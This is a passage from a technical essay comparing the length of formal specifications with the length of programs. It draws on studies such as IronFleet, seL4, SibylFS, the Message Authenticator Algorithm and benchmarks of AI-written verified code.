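Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects to the assumption that people write the whole specification in advance. *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (Brooker, 2025) describes specifying as a conversation in which a developer looks at what the AI has built and corrects it, and adds that critiques such as Dijkstra's miss this process of discovery. This is a good account of how people find out what they want, but adding the resulting decisions to the specification makes it longer, and a reviewer who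 reads only the specification will miss any that are recorded only in the code.

### Precise, deterministic and executable

The dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish whether a text is precise, whether it fixes a single output for each input, and whether it describes a procedure that a computer can run.

A precise specification can allow more than one output. Suppose Wayne's client wants results within half a kilometer of the true distance for trips of up to 100 miles. This requirement is exact, yet it permits conversion factors of both 1.609 and 1.61. It excludes 1.6, which is off by more than 0.9 kilometers at 100 miles. Symphony's retry formula is more specific than it needs to be if its users would accept any waits that grow to about five minutes.

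A text can also fix one output without describing a procedure. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a language in which people write only specifications and an AI writes the programs and proofs. For an ordinary function, the AI must prove that the specification leaves no choice of output:

```
for all x, o1, o2:
    pre(x) and q(x, o1) and q(x, o2)  implies  o1 = o2
```

Here *pre(x)* means that *x* is a valid input, and *q(x, o)* means that the specification permits output *o* for it. Another proof shows that at least one permitted output exists. The specification for finding the largest number in a list has two constraints: the result is in the list, and no element of the list is larger. Together they allow exactly one answer, but they don't describe how to find it. The function for reading a number from text is specified in reverse, by requiring its result to be the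 number that prints as that text.

Henniger and colleagues conclude that with a capable AI, the difference between a specification language and a programming language becomes "essentially meaningless". They are right about how people would use the two. In the "spec-as-source" approach described in *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), people edit only the specification and a tool regenerates the code, so the specification serves as the source code. Engineers already work this way when they generate embedded code from Simulink models. If "code" means whatever people write for a machine to translate, Gonzalez's title is true by definition, but this doesn't imply that the specification is as long as the program people would otherwise write.

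Requiring a single output can make a specification longer than a complete one has to be. For example, a specification for sorting customers by surname would fail the proof above unless its author added a rule for ordering customers who share a surname, which no user asked for.

Writing a specification in a formal language doesn't make it independent of the program either. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification as a logical statement about inputs and outputs alone. It contrasts this with translating a Python program into Rocq, a proof assistant, which would carry over the details of the algorithm. A reviewer would find the same loops and cases in the translation as in the Python.

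### Sorting and a discount rule

The two clauses for sorting leave out the algorithm and have almost nothing in common with insertion sort. Now suppose that a shop gives 5 percent off orders of at least $100 and 10 percent off orders of at least $500, and that members get another 2 percentage points. A formal specification might look like this:

```
total ≥ 500          implies  base = 10
100 ≤ total < 500    implies  base = 5
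total < 100          implies  base = 0
member               implies  rate = base + 2
not member           implies  rate = base
```

And here is a program:

```
def rate(total, member):
    if total >= 500:
        base = 10
    elif total >= 100:
        base = 5
    else:
        base = 0
    return base + 2 if member else base
```

The two texts contain the same thresholds, rates and cases, so a reviewer who understands one has in effect read the other. Gonzalez's second premise holds here. Wayne is also right that many programs satisfy the specification, but this does not reduce the reviewer's work.

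Sorting differs from the discount because it has a simple test for a correct answer, and that test leaves out how to find the answer. The only test the shop has given for the discount is to work out the rate and compare. A shorter requirement, such as "a larger order never gets a lower rate", is precise, but a program that gives nobody a discount would satisfy it. Allowing a range of rates wouldn't work either, because the shop will accept only one rate for each order. More tiers, products and exceptions would lengthen both the specification and the program, as with the shipping tariffs, unless the new rules followed a pattern.

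This division differs slightly from the one De Millo and colleagues drew between algorithms and real systems. Panchekha illustrates a simple specification with a textbook example, the definition of the Fibonacci numbers, which gives the first two numbers and makes each later one the sum of the two before it. A computer can run that definition as it stands, although slowly. Conversely, a billing system might contain a scheduling or search problem whose answers are easy to check.

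### Using code as the specification

If a complete specification and the program are nearly the same text, people could write the specification in an ordinary programming language. Dubray (2026) tested this in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, using a restaurant's payment software, which has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. Seven AI models read about 3,000 lines of source code and described how each action changes the state of a payment. They wrote the descriptions as a plain JavaScript function, as JavaScript for a particular library, and in TLA+, a specification language built on logic. Dubray compared the descriptions with 101 recorded steps of the real software.

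The plain function scored best or tied for best with every model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, matched 95.8 percent of the steps with the plain function, 79.6 percent with TLA+ and none with the library. TLA+ scored lower with the Claude models mostly because their TLA+ versions often gave no next state for an action that should have no effect, and the test could not score those steps. Dubray concludes that the results show only which form current models write most reliably, and "not the broad claim that code is a good specification language".

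The recorded steps also call for caution because they came from faulty software. In two of the recorded scenarios, the software accepted a partial payment of $16.80 for a $21.80 order and marked the order as paid. A description had to reproduce these errors to get a perfect score. It would then accurately describe what the program did, but proving the program correct against it would mean treating the errors as correct.

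Dubray found most of the faults by checking short requirements that were not transcribed from the code. One forbids any state in which the processor has charged the card, the register shows the payment as declined or canceled, and no payment record or note exists that would let the software recover the charge later. A model checker, which explores every reachable state of a model, found that staff could cancel a payment while the register was still creating it. The customer could then tap a card and pay for a canceled sale. The requirement is far from complete, since a register that refuses every card satisfies it, but the program can violate it.

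De Millo and colleagues had made the related point in 1979 that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if people derived the two independently. Even for the discount rule, a second text written from the shop's policy can expose a program that uses `> 500` where the policy uses "at least", but not if both authors misread the policy in the same way. Dubray's tests against a simulated payment processor missed a similar shared error. The simulation and the payment software used the same format for the reply to a duplicate request, so every test of that case passed, but the processor's own test service sent the reply in a different format that the software could not read.

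## What a program contains that its specification can leave out

The sorting specification is shorter than a sorting program because it leaves out the method. Specifications can also leave out fast data structures, the coordination of several machines and recovery from crashes, all of which take a lot of code. A specification can leave out any of these only if the people responsible would accept any way of handling it.

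### Faster methods and data structures

Timsort, which sorts lists in Python and arrays of objects in Java, finds stretches that are already in order, extends the short ones with a variant of insertion sort, and merges them in an order that keeps the merges balanced. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (Zhang, Zhao and Sanan, 2018) implements it in 500 lines of C. The two clauses that specify the eight lines of insertion sort also specify Timsort. Timsort also keeps equal elements in their original order, and specifying that takes a third clause.

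A specification can even use data structures that no computer could store. *IronFleet*, by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2015), presents IronKV, a verified key-value store that spreads its entries over several machines. The abstract description of its protocol has a table that assigns a machine to each of the infinitely many possible keys. The program instead stores a sorted list of key ranges, which it must split and update correctly whenever an administrator moves some keys to another machine.

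Efficiency explains little of the difference in length between a specification and a clean implementation, because a clean implementation contains no optimization. Efficiency matters only when the simple method is unacceptably slow. Insertion sort would need about 2.5 × 10^17 comparisons for a billion records in random order, so any acceptable program has to use a faster method. The specification then also needs a time limit, but that is usually one line.

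### Inverses and optima

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications to test whether AI can write programs that provably meet them. One task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of digits with the lowest digit first. In simplified notation, the specification is:

```
value(empty list)            = 0
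value(digit d, then rest)    = d + 2 * value(rest)

value(add(x, y))             = value(x) + value(y)
every digit of add(x, y) is 0 or 1
```

It defines how to read a binary number but leaves out how to carry, which is the part a programmer could get wrong.

A compressor's specification can also leave out the search for repeated passages, which makes up much of the compressor's code. Requiring that decompression return the original data is not enough, because that requirement, like the zlib theorem, permits plain copying. A complete specification has to limit the size of the output too. It could require that no shorter file decompress to the same data, or allow a margin of a few percent. If other programs must read the files, the specification still has to define the decompressor. That definition is much like a decompressor, so only the compressor's part of the work can be left out.

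A route planner's specification can require that the route follow existing roads and that no other route be shorter, without including the search algorithm that the program needs to find that route. But if a delivery company's definition of the best route includes tolls, rest breaks and special terms for 200 customers, the specification and the program both have to contain those details.

A specification is no shorter than a program when the natural description of the answer is already a way to compute it. In another task from the benchmark, the program must count the multiples of *k* that lie between *a* and *b*. The specification is the formula ⌊b/k⌋ − ⌊(a−1)/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and a program can just return its value. The specification could instead have been "the number of integers from *a* to *b* that *k* divides", which is easier to compare with the request but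 not meaningfully shorter.

### Several machines that behave like one

The other IronFleet system, IronRSL, runs copies of an application on several machines so that the service keeps running if some of them fail. Its main specification requires the same outputs as one machine running the application one request at a time. The program has to do several things that the main specification doesn't mention: cope with lost, delayed and duplicated packets, get a majority of the machines to agree on the order of requests, replace a leader that stops responding, and update machines that have fallen behind.

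Hawblitzel and colleagues give a smaller example, a lock that machines pass to one another. The specification's only data is a list of the machines that have held the lock. Each step adds one machine to the list, and any message announcing the holder in round *n* must come from the *n*th machine listed. A reader can see without studying the messages that transfer the lock that two machines never hold it in the same round.

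The saving shrinks when users can observe the coordination. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (Baumann, Beckert and colleagues, 2012) describes a call in PikeOS, an operating system used in aircraft, that changes a thread's priority. According to the manual, the call returns the thread's previous priority. But another thread can interrupt the call and change the priority before the call records the value to return, so the call may return a value the caller doesn't expect. A correct specification has to include the possible interruptions, so it can't treat the call as a single step.

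### Crashes

Suppose a program moves $50 from one account to another by changing two records on a disk, and the power can fail at any moment. A common solution is to write both new balances to a log, mark the log entry as complete, and only then change the records. After a restart, the program repeats complete entries and discards incomplete ones. The specification needs neither the log nor the order of the writes:

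```
after a crash and restart:             state = before  or  state = after
if the program confirmed the transfer: state = after
```

The second line is necessary because a program that undid every transfer on restarting would satisfy the first.

If the program saves time by confirming transfers before they reach the disk, a crash can erase several recent ones. The specification must then define which transfers may be lost. "The most recent ones, with no gaps" is still short, but the definition gets longer if different operations have different guarantees, as in many file systems.

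### IronFleet's line counts

Hawblitzel and colleagues published separate counts for specification, program and proof. They counted everything that was neither specification nor executable code as proof, including the conditions attached to internal procedures.

| Lines | IronRSL | IronKV | Shared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main specification | 85 | 34 | – |
| Specification of eventual progress | 167 | 98 | 208 |
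| Interface to network and operating system | – | – | 591 |
| Other specification | 41 | 42 | 134 |
| Program | 2,941 | 1,340 | 833 |
| Proof | 19,985 | 9,754 | 9,514 |

IronRSL's program is 35 times as long as its main specification, and IronKV's is 39 times as long. These ratios are the most favorable because they count only the main specification. Adding the other specification text written for IronRSL and all the shared specification text brings the total to 1,226 lines. The program and libraries have 3,774 lines, only three times as many. The same calculation for IronKV gives a factor of two. The 591 interface lines, which other programs could reuse, account for much of the difference between the ratios.

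IronRSL's main specification is also incomplete, because one machine running the application would satisfy it. The 167 lines about progress exclude that solution. They require that a client who keeps sending a request eventually receive a reply if any large enough group of machines keeps running and can communicate.

IronKV's main specification requires only a table with operations to read and write entries. A program that keeps a simple table on one machine would satisfy it in far fewer than 1,340 lines. Most of IronKV's code exists to increase throughput by using several machines, which the main specification does not require. The factor of 39 therefore comes from comparing the specification with a program that does much more than it requires, so it is poor evidence that the specification is shorter than a clean implementation.

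The figures don't cover crash recovery either, because neither system recovers from crashes that wipe its memory. Hawblitzel and colleagues left such recovery for future work.

### Specifications and proof annotations

Many verification tools require programmers to write annotations inside the code. Some are specifications, like the contracts in the secunet code. Others, such as invariants, only help the prover, and a reviewer can skip them.

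Published counts of annotations often combine those that state requirements with those that don't. Baumann and colleagues report five lines of annotation per line of code for parts of the PikeOS memory manager, and cite a ratio of at most three to one for Microsoft's Hyper-V, a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one computer). A smaller hypervisor had 7,700 annotation tokens (words and symbols) for 2,500 tokens of C. The tool used in all three projects doesn't mark which annotations are requirements, though Baumann and colleagues call the PikeOS figure an overhead of specification. They wanted the two kinds separated, partly because certifiers need to know exactly which requirements a proof covers.

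The ratios therefore don't show that the specifications were longer than the programs. IronFleet had 3.6 lines of annotation per line of code in its implementation layer, close to the hypervisor figures, but Hawblitzel and colleagues counted those lines as proof.

"Specification" can also mean a program in a modeling language. The 400 lines of specification that Zhang and colleagues report for Timsort are the algorithm itself, translated from Java. Their proof is mainly about the algorithm's record of pending merges and does not show that the output is sorted.

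### Operating system kernels

microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post, lists specification and code separately for six verified systems. The seL4 kernel has 4,900 lines of specification for 8,500 lines of code, a ratio of 1.7. The other three named systems are Ironclad (2.0), SeKVM (2.2) and CertiKOS (4.6). One unnamed system has more specification than code, with 600 lines and 500 lines.

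The seL4 ratio falls to about 1.5 if only verified code is counted, because Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports 7,500 lines of verified C. The post also corrects the usual figures for the seL4 proof, which Kleppmann quotes. People wrote 165,000 lines of the proof by hand, and tools generated the rest. Verifying seL4 itself took 11 of the 20 person-years, and much of the remainder went into reusable libraries.

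A kernel's users are other programs, which depend on the exact effect of each call, so its specification has to cover every call individually. In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) counted the lines of specification and code that belong to each call in the seL4 kernel. The length of a call's specification correlated strongly with the length of its code. Function points, a measure of functionality that they derived from the user manual, predicted neither length.

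We would expect this correlation if additional required behavior lengthens both the specification and the code. But the correlation doesn't show the ratio of their lengths, and it would be just as strong if every piece of code were 100 times as long as its specification. The study also covers only one system.

Small ratios need caution because the choice of language can change a line count by a factor of two. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) compares essentially the same specification of part of the x86 instruction set in three languages. It takes about 1,600 lines in Sail, 1,095 in Metamath Zero and 766 in Lean, excluding general library code. seL4's ratio of 1.7 is smaller than the ratio between the Sail and Lean counts.

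### The Message Authenticator Algorithm

From 1987 to 2001, international banking standards included the Message Authenticator Algorithm (MAA) to detect forged or altered payment messages. It computes a 32-bit code from a secret key and a message. The recipient, who has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the codes. In *Comparative Study of Eight Formal Specifications of the Message Authenticator Algorithm*, Garavel and Marsso (2018) counted lines, excluding blank lines, comments and standard libraries.

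| Text | Lines |
|---|---:|
| Program in C | 213 |
| Program in BASIC | 227 |
| VDM specification, 1990 | 275 |
| LOTOS, 1991 | 438 |
| Z, 1991 | 608 |
| LOTOS, 1992 | 641, plus 63 of C |
| LNT, 2016 | 543, plus C reused from LOTOS 1992 |
| REC, 2017 | 1,575 |
| LOTOS, 2017 | 266, plus 157 of C |
| LNT, 2017 | 268, plus 136 of C |

The C program includes 31 lines that Garavel and Marsso added to handle long messages, which the BASIC version doesn't handle. The REC specification is long partly because it contains 203 test cases and defines even binary addition from scratch. For the 2017 LNT version, Garavel and Marsso's conclusion gives a total of 345 lines, which doesn't match the separate counts.

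Every specification is longer than both programs, even the Z version, whose author tried to make it as abstract as possible. The banks needed one exact code for each key and message, and the only known way to check a code was to calculate it. One step, for example, combines a number with the constants 02040801 and BFEF7FDF, so both the specification and the program have to contain them.

Garavel and Marsso summarize another step, MUL1, as multiplication modulo 2^32 − 1, meaning the remainder after dividing the product by that number. This description is shorter than the algorithm's procedure, but it would need an extra rule to match the algorithm's results. The algorithm splits the 64-bit product into two halves, adds them and then adds any carry. For the inputs 2^32 − 1 and 1, this gives 2^32 − 1, while the remainder is 0. The two results are equivalent modulo 2^32 − 1, but later steps work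 on individual bits, so two banks that treated this case differently could compute different codes for the same message.

The banks' purpose was much easier to state than the calculation. They wanted only someone with the key to be able to produce a valid code. The eight specifications define the calculation, so a program could meet any of them without providing that protection. Researchers later found attacks on the MAA, including some that recovered keys, and by 2002 the ISO standards no longer included it.

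### Ratios in the vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues also measured a "spec ratio" for their benchmark to learn what makes a task difficult for AI. The ratio is the number of characters in each AI-written solution divided by the number in its specification. Success tended to fall as the ratio rose, though the length of the solution alone was a clearer predictor.

Their ratio is a poor measure of how much reading a specification saves, because the specifications include helper definitions and the solutions include proof text as well as code. Many of the solutions are also wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9 percent of the specifications too weak and another 15 percent badly translated. One specification was supposed to require a sorted list without duplicates, but a program that always returned the empty list satisfied it.

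### Where the savings are large

Going by the better-documented counts, a specification seems able to leave out the most when the hard part is producing the result, and the least when the hard part is defining the right result. The hard part of IronRSL is mostly making unreliable machines agree, which its users never see. The hard part of the MAA is the exact calculation, and the banks had to share all of it. Kernels fall in between, because they hide their internal data structures but other programs depend on the details of their calls.

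One system can have both kinds of difficulty. IronRSL's 85-line specification does not define the replicated application, which was only a counter in the performance tests. If the application were the French railroad's payroll, the specification could still leave out how the machines agree, but a reviewer would have to check more than 3,000 pay rates.

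## How permitting several behaviors changes a specification's length

People may accept several different results, as well as several ways of producing one. If nobody minds what order a program lists the files in a directory, the specification can permit every order. Permitting more behaviors can make a specification shorter or longer, depending mostly on whether it has to permit everything people would accept or only some of it.

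### Loose specifications are not vague

A system is nondeterministic if the same inputs can lead to different behaviors. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015) gives four examples from file systems. A call that is wrong in several ways can return any of several errors. A program may get fewer bytes than it asks for. A directory's names come in an order that depends on how the disk stores them. When two programs make calls at the same time, the outcome can depend on which one the operating system runs first.

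A rule can permit this variation and still be exact, as the half-kilometer margin does for the mile converter. The rule "A read of n bytes returns the next k bytes of the file, for some k from 1 to n" permits 4,096 replies to a request for the first 4,096 bytes of a long file and excludes all others. *Engineering with Logic*, an account by Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues of a formal model of TCP, calls it a common misconception that a rigorous and detailed specification must also be tight.

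A slow, obviously correct program can't serve as the specification of TCP, because it would show only some of the many behaviors TCP permits, and a correct implementation would often do something else. Bishop and colleagues instead wrote a relation that gives, for each state of a computer's TCP software and each event, all the states that may follow.

### The simplest acceptable result

Shen and Vereshchagin (2001), in *Logical operations and Kolmogorov complexity*, define the complexity of a set of texts as the length of the shortest program that produces at least one of them. This is the lowest complexity among the set's members, so they remark that the definition alone adds nothing really new.

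The same reasoning applies to M, the length of the shortest program whose outputs the people responsible would always accept. If they start to accept more behaviors, every program that was acceptable before still is, so M can only fall or stay the same. The lower limit on the length of a complete specification, M − c, changes by the same amount.

The shipping company's table had 500 independent tariffs of 16 bits each, or 8,000 bits. Suppose the company would accept any tariff within 128 cents of the listed one. A programmer can divide the range from 0 to 65,535 cents into 256 bands of 256 cents each and charge the middle of the band that contains the listed tariff. Eight bits identify a band, so the program's table shrinks to 4,000 bits.

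The specification doesn't have to shrink with the program. An obvious way to write it is "each tariff is within 128 cents of the one in this list", followed by the original 8,000 bits, which makes it about twice as long as the program. The company could instead use the table of bands as its specification. The table takes only 4,000 bits and would be complete, since it rules out every tariff the company would reject, but someone would have to check the bands against the original list at least once.

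### One forbidden text

Describing every acceptable result can take far more text than producing one of them. Suppose a program must print some 8,000-bit text other than r, the record of 8,000 coin tosses. The specification has to identify r, which almost certainly takes close to 8,000 bits, but a one-line program that prints 8,000 zeros meets the requirement.

The shortest exact description of the permitted texts is almost certainly about 8,000 bits long. If a description lets a computer decide whether a given text is permitted, a program can use it to go through all texts of 8,000 bits and print the one that is excluded, which is r. This program is only a few lines longer than the description, and a random record of 8,000 bits almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so the description can't be much shorter either. (The search would take far too long to run in practice,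 but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time.) *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the complexity of a finite set as the length of the shortest program that lists all its elements and stops. By this definition, the permitted texts also have a complexity of about 8,000 bits, because the missing text can be found from the full list.

A complete specification doesn't have to describe this set exactly, though. "Print 8,000 zeros" is complete because it rules out r. Similarly, a shop might print a six-character code on each order and want to avoid 2,000 offensive words. A complete specification that permits every acceptable code has to contain the list of words. "The code consists of six digits" is also complete and much shorter. It forbids millions of harmless codes, but that matters only if the shop needs more than a million codes.

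The long, exact description is necessary when the specification is used to fairly judge programs that other people have already written. Application developers also need it if they want to know everything their software might encounter. SibylFS, a formal model of file systems under POSIX, serves both purposes. POSIX is a standard for the interface between programs and Unix-like operating systems.

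### Renaming a file in SibylFS

Suppose a program tries to rename a file to the name of a non-empty directory. The call could fail because the destination is a directory, because it already exists or because it isn't empty. Each reason has its own error code, and a file system returns the code for whichever reason it checks first. The Open Group's POSIX text permits any applicable error and leaves the order of detection undefined.

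In SibylFS, a rename does nothing if the source and the destination are the same. Otherwise the model applies five groups of checks. They cover invalid combinations of source and destination, attempts to rename the root directory, attempts to move a directory into its own subdirectory, missing parent directories, and permissions. An operator written `|||` combines the groups as if they ran in parallel, so an error from any of them is permitted. In simplified notation:

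```
errors = combination_errors ∪ root_errors ∪ subdirectory_errors
         ∪ parent_errors ∪ permission_errors

if errors is empty:   the rename succeeds
otherwise:            the call returns any one member of errors
```

The model is loose only about which error a failed call returns. Ridge and colleagues proved that an earlier version always determines whether a call succeeds or fails, unless the system runs out of some resource. Checking against the model can also reveal a wrong error. For example, one file system on Linux returned a permissions error when asked to rename an empty directory to the name of a nonempty one, but the model permits only "already exists" and "not empty" in that case.

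Leaving the order of the checks open saves almost no text. Five groups of checks have 120 possible orders, so identifying one takes less than seven bits. A program needs no extra text to set the order, because its programmer has to write the checks in some order anyway. The checks themselves take up the space in both the specification and the program.

The operator lets the specification permit several behaviors without becoming much longer. Any combination of the five groups may report errors at once, which gives 31 combinations. Without an operator like this, the model's author might have had to write out the permitted errors for each one.

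### Listing a directory that changes

A program reads a directory by opening it and then calling `readdir` repeatedly. Each call returns one name, until the file system reports the end. If the directory doesn't change in the meantime, the program gets every name exactly once, in any order. Allowing any order keeps the specification short. To require the order that a real file system uses, the specification might have to describe how that file system lays out directories on the disk.

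The difficulty starts when another program creates or deletes files during the listing. A name that stays in place must appear exactly once. A name may or may not appear if the program creates the file during the listing, deletes it before the listing reaches it, or deletes it and creates it again under the same name.

A program can follow these rules by copying the names when it opens the directory:

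```
on opening:   names = copy of all names in the directory
on reading:   remove one name from the copy and return it,
              or report the end if the copy is empty
```

It returns deleted names and misses new ones, both of which the rules permit. But comparing the directory's contents at opening with its current contents isn't enough to judge other file systems. A name that somebody deleted and then restored is in both, so it would look untouched, and the test would wrongly insist that it appear. The model has to follow every change made since the opening. SibylFS does this with one set of names that must still appear and another of names that may. Simplified, the rules are:

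```
on opening:          must = all names in the directory;  may = nothing
when x is deleted:   if x is in must, move it to may
when x is created:   add x to may
on reading:          return any name in must or may and remove it,
                     or, if must is empty, report the end
```

A program opens a directory containing files a, b and c and reads the name a, so b and c must still appear in the listing. Another program then deletes b, creates d and restores b. Now only c must appear, while b and d may. If nothing else changes, there are 11 permitted ways for the listing to continue: c alone, c and one other name in either order (four ways), or all three names in any order (six ways). The copying program can produce only two of them, b then c or c then b.

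Ridge and colleagues describe a good specification of this command as conceptually more complex than any particular implementation. An implementation returns some list of names, while the model has to describe every permitted sequence and exclude the rest. MIT's *SibylFS*, a set of lecture notes about the model, makes the same point and gives two reasons to want such a specification anyway. It helps developers understand which behavior they can rely on, and it can be used to check many file systems. The comparison covers only the rules for listing. A real file system also has to find the names in blocks on a disk, which the model leaves out.

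A team that wants one new file system could avoid most of this complexity. If application developers accept slightly outdated names, "The listing contains each name present at opening exactly once, in any order" is a complete specification, about as short as the copying program. But the file system then has to store all the names, possibly millions, for every open directory. The rules with two sets also permit a file system that reads the directory gradually as the program requests names.

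### Permitted behaviors that cause trouble

When several programs work together, it can be hard to predict whether people would accept everything a loose specification permits. For example, TCP sends data in segments that can overlap. Suppose one segment carries bytes 1 to 6 and another carries bytes 4 to 9, with different values for the three bytes they share. Bishop and colleagues let the receiver combine them in any reasonable way, because they expected implementations to differ. But a firewall might then keep the first version of the shared bytes and approve the data, while the computer behind it keeps the second version, which the firewall never inspected.

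Each program behaves acceptably by itself, and the harm comes from their different choices. One more rule, such as counting only the first copy to arrive, would prevent it. Bishop and colleagues suggest minimizing this kind of looseness in new protocols. If TCP added the rule, any existing implementation that keeps the later copy would become incorrect.

Users can also come to depend on one of several permitted behaviors. A de facto standard is the behavior that existing implementations show or that existing users rely on, whatever the written standard requires. Bishop and colleagues distinguish the two because a new application has to cope with everything existing implementations do, whereas a new implementation has to satisfy every assumption existing applications make. Suppose a photo viewer shows pictures in the order the file system lists them, and its users expect alphabetical order.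 The specification for a replacement file system then needs only the extra words "in alphabetical order". If the users instead rely on an order that comes from the old disk layout, the specification may need to include part of the old file system's algorithm.

### The refinement paradox

Permitting several behaviors can also let a program reveal a secret without violating the specification. Suppose a cash machine prints a four-digit reference number on each receipt, and the specification permits any number from 0000 to 9999. A program that prints the customer's four-digit PIN refines this specification, since the PIN is one of the permitted numbers.

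In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) reduces the problem to two variables, a visible v and a hidden h. The specification "choose any value for v" reveals nothing about h, but ordinary refinement allows a programmer to replace it with "set v to h", which reveals h's value. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. In *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, Kammüller (2024) describes the same difficulty for noninterference, the requirement that no information flow from secret data to people without clearance. A specification can satisfy noninterference even when a program that refines it does not.

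Requiring the reference number to differ from the PIN would not stop a program from leaking the PIN, because the program could print the PIN plus one. No single receipt is wrong, so a test oracle that examines one trace at a time cannot find the fault. The specification has to relate possible runs to each other, for example by requiring that the same reference numbers be possible whatever the PIN is.

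Morgan's solution is a stricter form of refinement. It tracks the values the secret could still have, given everything an observer has seen, and no refinement step may shrink that set. A four-digit secret still has 10,000 possible values after "choose any value for v" but only one after "set v to h", so the first can no longer be refined to the second. The specification needs little extra text, mainly labels for what is visible and what is hidden.

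Under the stricter relation, a secret counts as revealed as soon as it enters a visible variable, even if the program overwrites it immediately. Suppose a program sets the visible variable v to the secret h, then sets v to 0, and finally chooses any value for v. A programmer would normally feel free to delete the second step, because it has no effect on the final value, and the last step, because it may choose the value v already has. Only "set v to h" remains, which reveals h. Morgan wanted to keep such simplifications because programmers need to be able to check a small change without searching the whole program for secrets. The original program must therefore count as revealing h too.

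### Putting detail back into seL4's specification

Another solution is to permit only one behavior. If the cash machine's specification required reference numbers to count upward from 0000, no program that met it could use them to reveal a PIN.

Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, took a similar approach to prove that the seL4 kernel prevents unauthorized flows of information between partitions, each with its own programs and memory. They proved this for the 4,970-line abstract specification and used the existing refinement proof to extend the result to the C code. They estimate that this took about a tenth of the effort of working with the C code directly. The approach required a form of noninterference that ordinary refinement preserves, so the specification could not leave open any choice that a partition might observe. For example, if the kernel were free to run any waiting program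 next, one partition's secrets could influence when another partition runs. Murray and colleagues added a scheduler that gives the partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order. Their proof does not cover leaks through precise timing.

In June 2012, Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* reported that its proof needed a largely deterministic specification, and that writing one by hand would duplicate about 98 percent of the existing text. By that estimate, only about 100 lines needed replacing, though their replacements could be longer.

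To avoid keeping two nearly identical specifications, the group used a technique that Matichuk and Murray had introduced in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*. The specification's description of the kernel's state includes an extra field but leaves its contents open. Each proof can fill the field with as much detail as it needs, and proofs that need no extra detail can use a more abstract version. General Dynamics C4 Systems' *Abstract Specification Instantiations* (2014), a file from the seL4 sources, fills the field in two ways, one of which gives the largely deterministic version. The file has 658 lines including comments, about 13 percent of the abstract specification's length. The addition was probably small because seL4's specification already left few choices open.

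## POSIX file systems

Programs on Unix-like systems access files through calls such as `open`, `read`, `mkdir` and `rename`, which the POSIX standard describes in English. The standard leaves the layout of data on disk to each file system, so a specification can omit the layout but must cover the results of the calls, including the many ways they can fail. In slides titled *A Concurrent Specification for POSIX File Systems*, Ntzik, da Rocha Pinto and Gardner (2016) count more than 50 interfaces and more than 20 base definitions in the part of POSIX that deals with files.

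### From a path to a file

Suppose a program asks to create the directory `/home/ann/drafts/may`. The operating system starts at the root directory, looks up `home` there, looks up `ann` in `home`, and so on. This procedure is called path resolution. At every step, the name may be missing or belong to an ordinary file, or the user may lack permission to search the directory. The name may also belong to a symbolic link, a small file that holds another path. The system must resolve that path before it can continue, and a chain of links may lead back to its start.

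The last name in a path follows special rules. `mkdir` fails if the name exists, while `rmdir` fails if it doesn't. If the name is a symbolic link, some calls follow the link, others act on the link itself, and `open` can do either, depending on its flags. A slash at the end of the path makes the system more likely to follow the link. While building the SibylFS model, Ridge and colleagues found that real systems treat final slashes in a seemingly ad hoc way, even when no links are involved. For example, the path `/tmp/f.txt/` should cause an error if `f.txt` is an ordinary file, but Linux sometimes accepts it.

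A specification has to include the error codes because programs act on them. An installer can continue if a directory already exists, but has to stop if it lacks permission to create one. Calls that take two paths have the most cases, since either path can cause an error and the two can also conflict, as when a program tries to move a directory into itself. SibylFS comes with 2,500 generated test scripts for `rename` alone, while the Open Group's own POSIX test suite has about 50 tests for it.

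SibylFS handles all paths in one place. Its path resolution module turns each path into one of four results, simplified here:

```
resolve(path) =   directory d
                | file f, called n in directory d
                | nothing called n in directory d
                | error e
```

`mkdir` needs the third result, and most other calls treat it as a failure. The rules for each call use only these results, so they need not mention slashes or links. The POSIX text, by contrast, repeats the common errors under each function, and the copies had become inconsistent. Ridge and colleagues noticed this when clauses in their model that should have matched did not. They reported problems with `link`, `mkdir` and `open` to the standard's maintainers, who resolved them.

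### The size of SibylFS

SibylFS has 5,981 lines, not counting comments. Ridge and colleagues wrote it in Lem, a specification language that resembles a functional programming language.

| Part of the model | Lines |
|---|---:|
| File system commands | 1,388 |
| POSIX interface and processes | 818 |
| State (contents of files and directories) | 502 |
| Path resolution | 291 |
| Types | 888 |
| Permissions | 208 |
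| Prelude and monads (general-purpose definitions) | 286 |
| Formal properties | 1,103 |
| Support files | 497 |

Path resolution and permissions together take 499 lines, a twelfth of the model, because the model describes each only once. The commands and their error cases take far more. The formal properties presumably state facts about the model, so a reviewer who wanted only the required behavior might skip them and read the remaining 4,878 lines.

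Ridge and colleagues proved one such fact for an earlier version: a call that returns an error leaves the files unchanged. This single rule applies to every call and can expose serious faults. On FreeBSD, calling `open` with certain flags on a symbolic link to a directory returned an error but also replaced the link with a new file.

The model has four variants, for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. Where POSIX leaves behavior undefined, the POSIX variant can record that anything may happen, but the other three describe what the real systems do. They also include known departures from the standard. For example, `pwrite` writes at a position that the program chooses, but on Linux it ignores that position if the program opened the file for appending. The published line counts don't separate the variants, so a specification for Linux alone would be shorter than 5,981 lines by an unknown amount.

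### Five thousand failures and a few rules

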